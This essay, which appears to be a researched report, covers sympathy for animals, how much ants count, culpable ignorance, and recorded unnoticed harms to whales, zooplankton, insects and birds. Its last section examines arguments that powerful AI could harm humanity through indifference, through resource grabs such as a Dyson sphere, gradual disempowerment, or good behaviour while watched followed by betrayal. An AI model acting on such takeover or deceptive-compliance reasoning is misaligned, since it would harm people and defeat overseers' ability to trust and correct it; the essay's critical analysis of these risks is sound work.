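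Critics can reply that "goal" is a loose word here. A thermostat has a goal in the sense that it corrects departures from a set temperature, but few people worry about its interests. Levin's measure compares the reach of the goals that different agents can pursue, which does not show whether an agent feels anything.

### Who gets our sympathy

People do not sympathise equally with all living things. Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre (2019), in *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time*, showed each participant 22 pairs of photographs drawn from 52 species, ranging from humans and other apes to plants and a fungus. Some participants picked the organism whose feelings they thought they understood better, and the rest picked the one they would save first if both were about to die. The analysis used the answers of 2,347 of the 3,509 participants, all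 adult Europeans who had answered consistently. A species' score is the share of its appearances in which participants chose it.

Scores for empathy ranged from 0.91 down to 0.12, and those for compassion from 0.79 to 0.08. Both were lower for species whose last common ancestor with humans lived longer ago. Empathy levelled off at about 611 million years, with an uncertainty range of 518 to 703 million. On the fitted line, lampreys and all more distant relatives, including insects, score about equally low. Miralles and colleagues think that people respond to features they share with an animal, such as a head with a face at the front, and that closer relatives share more of these.

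Raters' empathy for a species and their willingness to save it had a correlation of 0.87, but a few species broke the pattern. Raters were far less willing to save the tick than its empathy score would suggest, and more willing to save the oak and the great white shark. Oaks and sharks are big, and earlier studies had found that people prefer larger animals. The tick is a parasite, so raters may have disliked it.

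Forced choices show which animals people favour, but not how much they care about each one. Somebody who always saves the chimpanzee before the beetle may still care a good deal about beetles. A photograph can also make a tick look as large as a shark, so the study doesn't measure how much sympathy an animal loses by being tiny. *Self-perceived empathic abilities of people with autism towards living beings*, a 2022 study by the same group, adds that no cultural factor, such as diet or belief, could account for the pattern. But *Why Humans Prefer Phylogenetically Closer Species* (Ragusa, 2025) reports that people often feel more compassion after learning how clever octopuses are or how bees cooperate.

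### How much an ant counts

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith once lived with friends in a house that had many ants. After waiting for weeks and trying red pepper and cloves, the household put out sugary bait laced with borax, a slow poison that ants carry back to the colony. Carlsmith had agreed to the plan but had not set the bait himself. When he remarked in passing that he hoped the household would be forgiven, his girlfriend answered seriously that there would be no forgiveness. He realised that he had been hoping for some kind of moral permission and had hardly taken in that ants were dying because of a choice he had made.

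Carlsmith argues that people who kill one thing for the sake of another should face what they are doing and take responsibility for it, though he does not claim that ants matter morally and is still unsure whether the decision to kill them was wrong. People find many ways to avoid facing what they do. For example, washing bed sheets kills dust mites. Most people washed their sheets long before they heard of dust mites, and when they do hear, they tend to conclude that killing them must be all right because everybody washes sheets. Some of Carlsmith's readers thought he would have done more good by spending the time he worried about ants on paid work and giving the wages to charity, but another reader doubted that he would have used the time that way.

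This kind of avoidance falls somewhere between unwitting harm and indifference. Carlsmith knew about the ants but had arranged things so that knowing did not trouble him.

Looking at the ants does not settle how much they count. Jeff Sebo and Andreas Mogensen, in *The ant you can save*, imagine somebody passing an ant that is struggling in a puddle and could climb out on a twig. They separate the scientific question of whether ants are sentient from the ethical question of whether only sentient beings deserve concern, and both of these from the practical question of which policies people could keep up. Their proposal is to give stronger protection to beings that are more likely to be sentient and weaker protection to those that are less likely. The simplest way to put this into numbers is

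expected weight = *p* × *m*,

where *p* is the probability that the being is sentient and *m* is the weight it would have if it were. If there is a 10 per cent chance that an ant is sentient, and a sentient ant would count for a hundredth of a person, then an ant counts for a thousandth of a person.

Roger Dearnaley, who writes about what values a superintelligence should have, thinks ants are too numerous to be given the same moral weight as people. There are about 20 quadrillion ants, or 2.5 million for every human. If each counted as much as a person, a superintelligence that served everyone's interests would give human needs almost no weight. It would also have a reason to replace people with ants, because the resources that keep one person comfortable could support millions of ants. Dearnaley then tries giving more weight to cleverer animals, in proportion to the logarithm of the number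 of synapses (connections between nerve cells) in their brains. A human brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses and an ant's about 10⁸, so a person would get 14 units and an ant 8, and ants would still vastly outweigh people in total.

The table extends Dearnaley's figures to the probability-adjusted weights that Sebo and Mogensen's approach suggests.

| How to weigh an ant | One ant, if a person counts as 1 | All ants, if all people count as 1 |
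|---|---|---|
| Equally | 1 | 2.5 million |
| By the logarithm of synapses | 0.57 | 1.4 million |
| The same, with a 10 per cent chance of sentience | 0.057 | 140,000 |
| In direct proportion to synapses | 0.000001 | 2.5 |
| The same, with a 10 per cent chance of sentience | 0.0000001 | 0.25 |

The world's ants together outweigh humanity unless *p* × *m* is below about 0.0000004. A 10 per cent chance of sentience lowers their total only tenfold, so doubt about sentience can't change the result unless the doubt is extreme. The result depends almost entirely on *m*, which people disagree about even more than *p*. In 2023 Rethink Priorities published estimates of how intense animals' best and worst experiences are compared with a human's, already adjusted for the chance that the animal is not sentient. Its middle estimates were about 0.07 for a honeybee and 0.002 for a silkworm. If the silkworm's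 figure applied to ants, they would still outweigh humanity 5,000 to one.

Dearnaley considers weighting animals by the resources they need, which would remove the incentive to swap people for ants, but admits that this is a fudge with no moral justification of its own. In the end he counts animals only as far as humans care about them. That would turn the preferences that Miralles and colleagues measured into policy, giving ticks very little weight.

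A better reply is that replacing people with ants follows only if creating a new happy being is as good as helping an existing one and the superintelligence maximises the total. Many moral theories reject one or both of these assumptions. Even if ants' interests have a large total weight, their claim on resources need not be large, because it depends on how much good the next dollar would do, and ants have no use for schools or pensions. Birch's rule avoids adding up interests by requiring that the precautions against suffering in each activity be proportionate. Its difficulty is that the citizens who decide what is proportionate all belong to the larger party.

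These replies block the takeover by ants, but the number of ants harmed still matters. If an ant has even a thousandth of a person's moral weight, painfully killing a billion ants does as much harm as painfully killing a million people. Disliking this conclusion is weak grounds for rejecting it, so anyone who finds it incredible has to argue for a much smaller *m*.

### When not knowing is an excuse

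Ignorance usually excuses a person who causes harm. A nurse who harms a patient by giving the wrong drug is not to blame if the manufacturer mislabelled the bottle. Philosophers call ignorance culpable when a person is at fault for not knowing. In an influential 1983 article, the philosopher Holly Smith described a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes with too much oxygen. The doctor meant well but was at fault for not having bothered to read a recent issue of a medical journal that explained the danger.

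The law draws a related distinction. A reckless person knows about a serious risk and takes it without good reason. A negligent person is unaware of a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. The American judge Learned Hand gave a famous test of carelessness in 1947. Somebody is negligent if they skip a precaution when

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of taking it, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss.

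Suppose that Gulliver strolls through the Lilliputian capital at midday, without warning anyone or looking down, and crushes a man he never saw. The harm is unwitting, because he does not know that he is killing anyone. But he knows that the streets are full of people and could easily have checked the ground, so he is reckless, and not having seen the man is no defence. Now suppose that a shipwrecked sailor who has never heard of Lilliput staggers ashore in the dark and treads on a man sleeping on the beach, killing him. Nothing in the sailor's experience suggests that people six inches tall exist, so on his evidence *P* is practically zero, and he is blameless.

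Voltaire's travellers fall between these two. The Saturnian sincerely believed that the Earth was empty, but he decided this hastily, so his ignorance is partly his own fault. Micromegas is harder to judge. He suspected that the planet might have inhabitants too small to see, so he knew that each further step might harm them. He had no way to check until his necklace broke, but as a regular visitor to strange planets he might have thought to bring a microscope. Checking usually becomes easier as a party grows more capable, which leaves it with less excuse for not doing so.

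Some philosophers, including Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman, think blameworthy ignorance is rare. If ignorance excuses unless the person is to blame for it, then blaming them requires an earlier moment when they knew they ought to find out and chose not to. Many careless people never had such a moment. Someone brought up to think nothing of insects has probably never knowingly skipped a check for them. Critics of this view answer that we blame a driver who forgets to look in the mirror because the driver could and should have looked, whatever they were thinking at the time.

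Hand's test raises a further problem, because *L* depends on how much the victim counts. A farm manager who gives almost no weight to mice will calculate a tiny *P* × *L* and so never be negligent by that test, however many nests the machines destroy. A standard of negligence therefore can't rely on the values of the person being judged. Courts instead use the standard of a reasonable person, but there is no agreement on what a reasonable person owes to an ant. Birch's list of sentience candidates could serve as a start. Once a society has put insects on such a list, insect farmers can no longer plead that they never thought about whether insects might be sentient.

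Carlsmith imagines people who have danced on the grass and cooked over open fires for centuries, believing that they are the only creatures that can feel. Then one of them invents a microscope and discovers that a thin slime covering everything is a civilisation, with its own art and religion, which they have been trampling and burning. They can no longer use ignorance as an excuse. Carlsmith asks whether they would take a pill to forget what they learned. Anyone who did would go back to doing the harm unwittingly, and would be to blame for all of it.

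## Recorded cases of unnoticed harm to animals

People have several times discovered that they were killing animals without noticing. Ships run over whales, air guns used in oil exploration may kill plankton, cars hit insects, and birds fly into windows. None of these animals can complain. Such cases help test whether finding out about a harm is enough to make a well-meaning agent stop it. But they involve humans with human motives, so they cannot by themselves show what another kind of agent would do.

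### Whales and ships

A blue whale weighs around 100 tonnes and a large container ship 100,000 tonnes or more. If the ship is travelling at 15 knots and catches the whale on its bow, it slows by about 0.015 knots, which nobody on board would feel. The crew may not see the whale either, because the bridge is often a long way behind the bow and the containers hide the water just ahead. The conservation organisation Ocean Wise (2024) published a photograph of a dead blue whale wrapped around the bow of a container ship in Colombo, Sri Lanka. Some crews learn of a collision only when they reach port with the whale still on the bow, and they may never learn of it if the whale slides off and sinks.

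Nobody knows how many whales die from ship strikes. Ocean Wise says that ships injure or kill thousands each year. Bodies that wash ashore give only a minimum count, so researchers estimate total deaths from the movements of whales and ships. In the most conservative version of a 2017 model of the US West Coast, estimated deaths were 7.8 times the recommended US limit for blue whales, 2.7 times for fin whales and 2 times for humpbacks.

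In *Ship collision risk threatens whales across the world's oceans* (2024), Nisi, Welch and colleagues mapped the risk of collisions worldwide for those three species and for sperm whales. They used 435,000 recorded whale locations to predict how heavily whales use each part of the ocean, then multiplied this by an index of shipping traffic that gives faster ships more weight. The traffic data came from more than 35 billion position reports by 176,000 ships. Large ships travel through about 92 per cent of the four species' ranges. More than 15 per cent of the ocean is at least as dangerous as the waters off California, where collisions kill more whales than US law allows. The map shows estimated risk rather than counted deaths, and may exaggerate the danger off China, Japan and Korea, where the model predicts good whale habitat but whaling may have left few whales.

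Ships are much less likely to kill whales when they slow down. According to a 2007 analysis of past collisions, a strike has an estimated 21 per cent chance of killing the whale at 8.6 knots and a 79 per cent chance at 15. Since 2008 the United States has required most vessels at least 65 feet long to travel at 10 knots or less in certain areas off its east coast during the seasons when North Atlantic right whales use them. The rule cut the risk of a fatal collision by an estimated 80 to 90 per cent, according to a 2013 study. Travelling at 10 knots instead of 15 adds three hours and twenty minutes to a journey of 100 nautical miles.

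Few places have such rules. Nisi and colleagues defined hotspots as the most dangerous 1 per cent of the map for each species, and found protective measures of any kind in fewer than 7 per cent of them. Mandatory measures covered 0.54 per cent of the hotspots for blue whales, 0.27 per cent of those for humpbacks and none of those for fin or sperm whales. In the eastern North Pacific, 41 per cent of blue whale hotspots have some measure, compared with under 1 per cent in the Indian Ocean, which has most of the world's blue whale hotspots. Speed limits over another 2.6 per cent of the ocean's surface would cover every hotspot. More than 95 per cent of the hotspots lie in waters where a single country has jurisdiction over marine resources, so countries could introduce most of these limits without a treaty.

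### Zooplankton and air guns

Survey ships tow arrays of air guns that release bursts of compressed air underwater every seven to ten seconds. The echoes show where the rock under the seabed might hold oil or gas. The crew cannot see most of the animals around the guns. Zooplankton, the animals that drift with ocean currents, are mostly microscopic, and about three-quarters of them are small crustaceans called copepods. Copepods have no ears, and their bodies are about as dense as seawater, so biologists assumed that a pressure wave would do them little damage. The few studies on this had found no harm more than 10 metres from a gun. Even if every animal within that distance died, a survey would kill less than 1 per cent of the plankton in its area.

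McCauley and colleagues (2017), in *Widely used marine seismic survey air gun operations negatively impact zooplankton*, reported a far larger effect. On two consecutive days, they fired a single small air gun along a 1.6-kilometre line in Storm Bay, Tasmania. They took net samples before and after the gun passed and used a dye to tell living animals from dead ones. Within an hour, the median catch fell by 64 per cent, and two to three times as many animals were dead. All the krill larvae died. On sonar, the team also saw a hole open in the cloud of plankton. The effects extended at least 1.2 kilometres, the furthest distance they sampled. In a news article republished by Scientific American (2017), team member Jayson Semmens called invertebrates "the forgotten ones" and said that earlier research may have concentrated too much on whales.

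*Potential impacts on zooplankton of seismic surveys* (Richardson, Matear and Lenton, 2017), a report funded by the Australian oil and gas industry, describes several features of this result as puzzling. The share of dead animals did not fall with distance from the gun, although the sound grew weaker. The catch shrank too quickly for dead animals to have sunk out of reach, and small copepods, which swim less than 10 metres in an hour, could not have fled. The study also had only 24 net samples, 12 of them taken after the gun had passed. A different body of water with fewer live plankton might have drifted in on both days, though Richardson and colleagues thought this unlikely.

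They nevertheless used the reported deaths to simulate a full commercial survey. On average, 19 per cent of the animals were dead in the samples taken without the gun and 45 per cent in those taken after it, so the gun would have killed (0.45 − 0.19) / (1 − 0.19), or 32 per cent, of the animals that were alive. The simulated survey covered about 2,900 square kilometres in 35 days and removed 22 per cent of the zooplankton biomass there. Three days after it ended, biomass was back to 95 per cent of its normal level, which benefits fish that eat plankton, because copepods breed quickly and currents carry in new ones to replace those that died. Without currents in the simulation, the loss rose to 35 per cent and recovery took 26 days.

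Experiments with caged animals found much less harm. In *Airgun blasts used in marine seismic surveys have limited effects on mortality*, Fields, Handegard and colleagues (2019) hung bags of copepods up to 25 metres from two larger guns. Immediate deaths were significantly higher than in the control bags only within 5 metres. After a week, deaths were 9 per cent higher than in the controls at 10 metres and not significantly different at 20. The team did the experiments in 2009 and 2010, years before McCauley's paper. According to Bigelow Laboratory's *Study Probes Seismic Blast Impacts on Zooplankton* (2020), Fields thought it important to share the data after learning of the Australian result. Other findings of little or no harm may still be unpublished, because nobody has had a reason to go back to them.

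Vereide, Utne-Palm and colleagues (2025), in *Zooplankton mortality and distribution around a seismic survey*, worked next to a commercial survey in the North Sea. Wild copepods were no more likely to be dead near the air guns than far away. In small bags placed within about 1.2 kilometres of the guns, 25 per cent of the copepods died within a week, compared with about 12 per cent of the controls. But 22 per cent also died in bags more than 6 kilometres away, so it is hard to be sure that the guns caused the deaths. A trial with larger groups found no significant difference. Vereide and colleagues also point out that McCauley's team had not ruled out deaths from the propeller of the sampling boat, and that between 12 and 60 per cent of zooplankton can be dead even without air guns.

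Air guns kill some zooplankton a few metres away, but studies disagree about whether they kill many at a kilometre. This may be partly because the studies tested different species. McCauley's samples contained small copepods and krill larvae, while Fields and Vereide mainly tested larger copepods. *Physiological effects of anthropogenic sound on aquatic animals*, a 2026 review, still describes the results for invertebrates as mixed.

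The discovery led quickly to more research but to little protection. The industry association, APPEA (2017), had commissioned the simulation, and the report is dated six days after McCauley's paper was published. Australia's offshore regulator, NOPSEMA (2021), told a Senate inquiry that it needed to consider the effect on available biomass, not on individual zooplankton. It recommended that companies avoid the places and seasons richest in plankton and run their survey lines across the current, so that they do not hit the same animals repeatedly. The regulator resembles the manager in Fulton's model, who follows a town's average and loses track of its streets, except that the regulator knows about the individuals and has decided not to consider the effect on them.

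NOPSEMA's *Acoustic impact evaluation and management* (2020) tells companies to assess the effects on plankton and to adopt every available safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the environmental benefit. Like Learned Hand's test of negligence, this standard gives little protection to anything assigned little value. If a copepod counts only as food for fish, saving one that another will soon replace has almost no benefit.

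The same ships take much more care with whales. They usually carry observers to watch for whales, and crews raise the noise gradually at the start so that whales have time to leave, but plankton cannot swim out of the way. In its reply to the Senate inquiry, the Australian Government (2021) merely "noted" requests to support quieter technology and pay for more research, and it rejected a levy on the industry to fund research. It promised a national guideline on underwater noise, and the animals it named were whales and their relatives, turtles, seals and dugongs.

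### Insects and cars

Drivers notice the insects that stick to their windscreens, but each driver sees only those killed by one car. In 2011 the Dutch biologist Arnold van Vliet asked drivers to count the insects on their number plates, and the average was about two for every 10 kilometres. The front of a car is at least forty times as large as its plate, which suggests eight insects per kilometre. Van Vliet multiplied this by the distance driven in the Netherlands and got 800 billion insects in six months. He assumed that seven million cars drive 200 billion kilometres a year, or more than 28,000 kilometres each. Dutch cars average about half that distance, so 400 billion would be nearer. Both estimates rest on the assumption that insects hit every part of the front equally often.

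In a Canadian study from 2015, researchers collected dead insects along two kilometres of highway in Ontario, scaled up the count, and concluded that North American roads may kill billions of pollinating insects every year. A short stretch of one highway is a weak basis for a figure about a continent, and the count missed insects that stuck to cars.

Most surveys of splattered insects are instead meant to track changes in insect numbers. In Bugs Matter, a British project, volunteers clean their number plate before a journey, count the insects on it afterwards and enter the number in an app. Buglife's *Bugs Matter survey shows ongoing decline in UK flying insects* (2025) reported in April that the count had fallen by 63 per cent since 2021. In November, with another summer's data, Buglife's *New data suggest that insect life continues to decline* (2025) put the fall at 59 per cent in five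 years. Both figures are alarming, but the estimated fall shrank when another summer was added, which shows how much a few summers can affect the result.

Comparisons with older data have the same difficulty. Butterfly Conservation's *More evidence of the need for urgent action for nature* (2022) reports a 64 per cent fall between 2004 and 2022, compared with 59 per cent between 2004 and 2021. It warns that nobody can tell how much of the extra drop the record heat of 2022 caused. If the 59 per cent fall to 2021 and the 63 per cent fall from 2021 to 2024 were both right, only about 15 per cent of the insects of 2004 would have been left by 2024. That could be true, but the estimate depends heavily on 2021 having been a normal year.

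These surveys estimate how many insects fly in front of cars, but not how much of the decline is due to cars rather than pesticides, lost habitat or the weather. Countryside Jobs Service's *Bugs Matter* asks for more volunteers in 2026 to help identify the causes. The count also falls when there are fewer insects left to hit, so someone who only wanted to kill fewer insects per journey would see the decline as progress.

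The volunteers know they are counting dead insects, and they keep driving. The project is concerned with insect populations and uses the deaths as a sample. I know of no country with a general speed limit to protect insects, but drivers have made way for a few attractive ones. In 2007 Taiwan closed a lane of a busy freeway while purple butterflies migrated across it, and put up nets to make them fly above the traffic.

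### Birds and windows

Birds fly into windows that reflect sky or trees. The occupants may be out when this happens, and cats, scavengers and cleaners remove many of the bodies. A household that finds one dead bird a year has no reason to suspect a national problem.

The ornithologist Daniel Klem made the first well-known estimate in 1990. He assumed that each building in the United States kills one to ten birds a year, which gave 98 million to 976 million deaths for the country's nearly 98 million buildings. *Bird–building collisions in the United States*, published in 2014, replaced this assumption with data from 23 studies and estimated 365 to 988 million deaths a year, with a median of 599 million. About 56 per cent of the deaths were at low-rise buildings, most of the rest were at houses, and less than 1 per cent were at skyscrapers.

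Those studies relied on birds found dead beside buildings, as Popular Science's *More than a billion birds could be dying from flying into buildings* explains, so they left out birds that were stunned, flew off and died elsewhere. American Bird Conservancy's *New Study Confirms Building Collisions Kill Over One Billion Birds Annually* (2024) describes an attempt to include them, using the outcomes of more than 3,150 birds taken to wildlife rehabilitation centres after collisions. Only about 40 per cent recovered well enough for release, and by applying that rate to all collisions the researchers estimated 1.09 billion deaths a year, according to Gizmodo's *Bird deaths from window strikes are way higher than we ever imagined*. This may be too high, because birds that people can catch are probably worse hurt than those that fly away. Klem has since combined rehabilitation records with five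 years of watching birds hit windows, and estimates 1.28 to 3.46 billion deaths a year, according to National Geographic.

Marks on glass prevent most bird collisions if they are too close together for a bird to try to fly between them. In 1978 David Willard of the Field Museum in Chicago began picking up dead birds outside McCormick Place, a convention centre on the lakeshore, and the museum went on to collect tens of thousands. Nearly 1,000 birds died there on a single night in October 2023, which drew international news coverage. The following summer the centre spent $1.2 million on covering its windows with a film of small dots. Deaths that autumn were about 95 per cent lower than a year earlier. That comparison overstates the film's effect because the earlier total includes the unusually deadly October night, but the Javits Center in New York reported a fall of about 90 per cent after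 installing patterned glass. Since 2021 New York City has required bird-friendly materials on the lower 75 feet of new buildings, but the law does not require owners to replace existing windows.

### What made people change

Discovery alone changed little in any of these cases. Birds kept dying at the windows of Chicago's convention centre during the 46 years between Willard's first visit and the installation of the window film. Off California, the US government asked ships in the Santa Barbara Channel to slow down for blue whales, and a 2012 study found that they hardly did. The shipping companies had been told about the whales, so this was no longer simply a failure to detect them. A captain may still not know that a particular whale is under the bow, but one who speeds through a known hotspot is risking a collision.

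| Harm | Detection | Recognition and weight | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships and whales | Crews often see and feel nothing | Most people credit whales with minds and like them | Speed limits in a few places |
| Air guns and zooplankton | Crews cannot see most of the animals | The regulator counts them mainly as food for other animals | Advice on the timing and direction of surveys |
| Cars and insects | Drivers see the remains | Most people give insects little weight | Almost none, except for some butterflies |
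| Windows and birds | People find some of the bodies | Most people like birds | Marked glass on some buildings |

People are more likely to prevent harm when doing so is easy, but they don't always do it even then. Slowing down delays ships by a few hours and saves fuel, yet most collision hotspots still have no speed limit. To spare insects, people would have to drive much less or much more slowly, and hardly anyone has proposed that.

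Mandatory speed limits have worked best. The one on the US east coast greatly reduced the danger to right whales, while the request to slow down in California achieved little. Nisi and colleagues also expect mandatory rules to save more whales than voluntary ones. Paying companies to slow down can also work. In 2014 a trial in the same channel offered shipping companies $2,500 for each slow trip, and seven signed up.

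But people have to want a law before they pass one, and sympathy affects whether they do. The survey ships are the best comparison, because the same crew, using the same air guns, watches for whales and ignores copepods. Taiwan's drivers slowed down for butterflies on a road where they presumably hit midges all year. These cases fit the finding by Miralles and colleagues that sympathy fell with evolutionary distance from humans, though beauty can make up for some of that distance, as it did for the butterflies. Sympathy is not the only reason to treat whales and copepods differently. Fewer than 400 North Atlantic right whales are left, so each death threatens the species, whereas copepods are among the most numerous animals on Earth. The evidence that air guns harm copepods at a distance is also disputed.

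These examples include only harms that someone discovered, so they may make people look more observant than they are. The discoveries came mostly from biologists and volunteers, who had to go looking, and seldom from the companies or owners responsible. Survey ships had been working off Norway since the late 1960s, but the first large field experiment on air guns and zooplankton, in Storm Bay, came about half a century later.

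## The argument that powerful AI would harm humans through indifference

Some of the people who warn about powerful AI think that humans could end up like the whales under the bow. They usually make the point with a comparison in which nobody means any harm. In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined an AI able to rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goals. Such an AI "neither hates you, nor loves you, but you are made out of atoms", and it has another use for them. (Most people quote a draft with slightly different wording.)

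When a teacher of AI asked the physicist Stephen Hawking whether fears of "evil AI" were a media invention, he replied that the danger is competence and not malice (Tegmark, 2015, *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*). He gave the example of someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who has nothing against ants, but if there is an anthill in the valley they are about to flood, "too bad for the ants". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the AI company OpenAI, made a similar comparison in interviews that The Guardian published as *Ilya* (2023). He said that people love animals, but when they want a road between two cities, "we are not asking the animals for permission". He expected truly autonomous AI to treat humans that way by default.

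The engineer and the road builders know that the animals are there, so the harm comes from indifference and is not unwitting. Both comparisons leave out how little it might take to avoid the harm. Someone with a spade could move the anthill in an afternoon. Road builders in many countries now put up fences and wildlife bridges, which have cut collisions with large animals by more than 80 per cent in Banff National Park in Canada. But people who care only slightly about animals usually do about as much as build a bridge, and they still build the motorway.

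The novelist Neal Stephenson offers a more hopeful comparison in *Remarks on AI from NZ* (2025). He points out that tiny mites live at the base of our eyelashes and eat dead skin. The mites and most of their hosts are unaware of each other, and the arrangement suits both. Perhaps humans could thrive in the same way on whatever far more powerful AIs throw away.

The mites are safe because people don't notice them, though. When they multiply enough to inflame the eyelids, people do notice, and since 2023 American doctors have been able to prescribe eye drops that kill them. The mites can also eat what our bodies discard, whereas a very large computer mostly discards heat, which people can't eat.

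### The premises

Apart from the mites, all these comparisons rest on the same argument:

1. A powerful AI acts on a scale that changes the conditions humans need in order to live.
2. Its goals give human welfare little or no weight.
3. Sparing humans would cost it something.
4. So it harms humans.

Yudkowsky explained the third premise to the economist Bryan Caplan in terms of opportunity cost, saying that an AI that leaves you alive gives up what it could have made from your atoms. In a point-by-point reply, Caplan (2016) agreed at least that AIs are not "automatically nice".

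The conclusion follows only if the AI generally does what best serves its goals. Even then, it can matter whether the AI places little value on leaving humans unharmed or none. An AI that places no value on it would harm humans whenever it gained anything by doing so, while one that places a little value on it would still spare them if it stood to gain even less from harming them.

An AI could therefore harm people because it does not notice them, in which case it never weighs *w* against *c*. It could notice them and not care, so that *w* is zero. Or it could care a little, so that *w* is above zero but less than *c*.

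### An AI that does not notice people

A language model trained on human writing and constantly dealing with people could hardly overlook us as Voltaire's Saturnian did. Stephenson compares chatbots to lapdogs, "acutely tuned in to humans" and there to make our lives easier. He expects other kinds of AI to be like ravens, which know about us but don't much care, or like dragonflies, to which a person is probably something huge, slow and usually too far away to matter.

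A program that balances a power grid might be a dragonfly in this sense. But the first premise requires an AI that can change living conditions all over the world, and such an AI would at first have to take people into account, because they own the land and the power stations and can switch computers off. *The Problem* (2025), a statement by MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is to get a ball up a hill. To that AI, anyone who interferes is an obstacle, just as a wall would be.

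A superintelligence would have a further reason to watch us. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might become a serious rival. Overlooking humanity altogether would therefore be a strategic mistake, which a very capable AI is unlikely to make. It could still overlook particular people, such as the inhabitants of one valley among the thousands it was considering flooding, if tracking them was not worth its attention.

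### Institutions that stop needing people

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues apply a weaker form of this worry to institutions in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They observe that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they could not run without human participation. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and songs and ideas survive only if people pass them on. If AI systems take over most of these roles, the institutions lose one of their main reasons to look after people.

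Individual income taxes and payroll taxes bring in about 85 per cent of US federal revenue, so the government has a financial interest in keeping people healthy, educated and employed. If most of its revenue came from AI companies instead, that interest would shrink. Governments that rely on oil revenue can often ignore their citizens.

People would still have votes and property, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that losing influence in one area would lead to losing it in others. Companies run by AI could lobby for laws that suit them, those laws could move more of the economy to AI, and AI-written news and entertainment could persuade people that these changes were good. A company that kept its slow human managers on principle would lose business to one that had replaced them. No AI system would have to seek power or disobey its owner for this to happen.

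Critics on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, have asked why nobody would notice the harm in advance. If AI systems do what their owners ask, voters can ask them whether a new law will hurt ordinary people, and get advice as good as any lobbyist's. Oil money also doesn't always corrupt a government, since Norway saves much of its own for future generations.

However, Norway was already a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969, so its example mainly shows the value of having good institutions beforehand. Good advice also helps only people who can act on it. A manager may know that replacing everybody with AI will turn out badly and still do it because a competitor has.

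This also seems closer to indifference than to a failure to notice people. A government that no longer needed its citizens could still use the census to find out who was poor. It would know what was happening to them but have less reason to do anything about it.

### An AI that notices people and does not care

Most people who make the argument have this version in mind, and Soares limits his essay to it. One reason he expects such an AI to kill us is that living things contain energy, which the AI could use to get started a little sooner. He recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a square metre of sunlight provides in a day, which is roughly right for land. But all the living matter on Earth, dried and burned, would release only about 2 × 10²² joules, as much as the Sun gives off in about fifty millionths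 of a second. Soares replies to objections of this kind that the AI can take both the Sun's energy and the biosphere's, and that an AI that cares nothing for us will do so if the biosphere yields more energy than it takes to collect.

The Sun is the bigger problem. A Dyson sphere is an imaginary shell of solar collectors that surrounds a star and captures all its light. An AI that built one would freeze the Earth without touching it. Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development reply that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would have no need to bother with our small part of it. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, answers with a calculation. The share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth is

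π*r*² / 4π*d*² = *r*² / 4*d*²,

where *r* is the Earth's radius, about 6,370 kilometres, and *d* its distance from the Sun, about 150 million kilometres. This comes to about 4.5 parts in ten billion, which is what the AI would lose by leaving a gap in the shell for us. The same share of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is $77. Arnault could easily afford to send you $77, but he won't do it just because he is rich.

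Yudkowsky also calculates how much energy it would take just to keep us alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that falls on Earth. Even if crops turned only half a per cent of their light into food, about a thousandth of Earth's sunlight would feed everyone. Arnault's bill would fall from $77 to about seven cents. An AI that wanted us to live could spare this energy even in a small solar system, but if *w* is zero, it would have no reason to give up even that much.

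An indifferent AI might still spare people who were useful to it, but only while it had no more efficient way to get what they offered. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and only about 3 million by 1960, once cars and tractors could do their work. Soares notes that the remaining horses survive largely because some people like them.

The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* (2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book from the same year, grants that a superintelligence with long-term plans and no particular wish for us to live happily would be "game over". The dispute is therefore mainly about whether an AI would act on such a large scale and whether it would give our interests no weight.

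A powerful AI might not act on a large scale if it were content with very little. Yudkowsky replies that if OpenAI built an AI that ran off into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He also points to Stockfish, a chess program that has no passions but defends every pawn because keeping pawns helps it win. A version that gave away a pawn or two when far ahead would be no simpler to build. A lazy AI might also build an energetic one, because that could be the easiest way to get its work done.

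Even an interest that seems harmless could lead an AI to seek more and more resources. Critics suggest completely mastering the game of Go as an example of a harmless interest, but Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so an AI with that goal could always use more electricity. An interest is safe in this respect only if the AI can finish with it, or if further effort soon stops being worthwhile.

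Yudkowsky argued in a 2008 chapter that nobody should assume an AI will share our sympathies or give our interests any weight, because the possible designs are so varied that two of them could differ more than a person and a petunia do. But companies build from a narrow part of the range of possible designs, and they train their systems on human writing with the aim of making them considerate. MIRI answers that training tends to produce rough substitutes for the intended goal. For example, natural selection favoured people who ate well and gave them a taste for sugar and fat, which helped them eat well until junk food was invented.

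The example is a good one, but it concerns a single case of a very different process. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a broader complaint, that the case for catastrophe is unfalsifiable. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, and they open by saying that critics tell them their work will destroy the world. They are right that a forecast becomes hard to test if it allows an AI to behave well for as long as humans can still stop it, because good behaviour would then count neither for nor against the forecast. But that doesn't make the forecast false, and an AI that intended to betray people later would have a reason to behave well now.

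According to *We are nowhere near AGI. That's bad*, Sutskever has since come to think that companies should build AI that cares about sentient life. The essay interprets this as a scientific prediction that intelligence will bring care with it, because understanding the world well requires imagining what it is like to be somebody else. But con artists also have to imagine this, and they use it to rob people. Empathy in the sense of knowing what others feel would help an AI recognize their interests, but wouldn't necessarily make it give those interests more weight.

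### Would it be enough to care a little?

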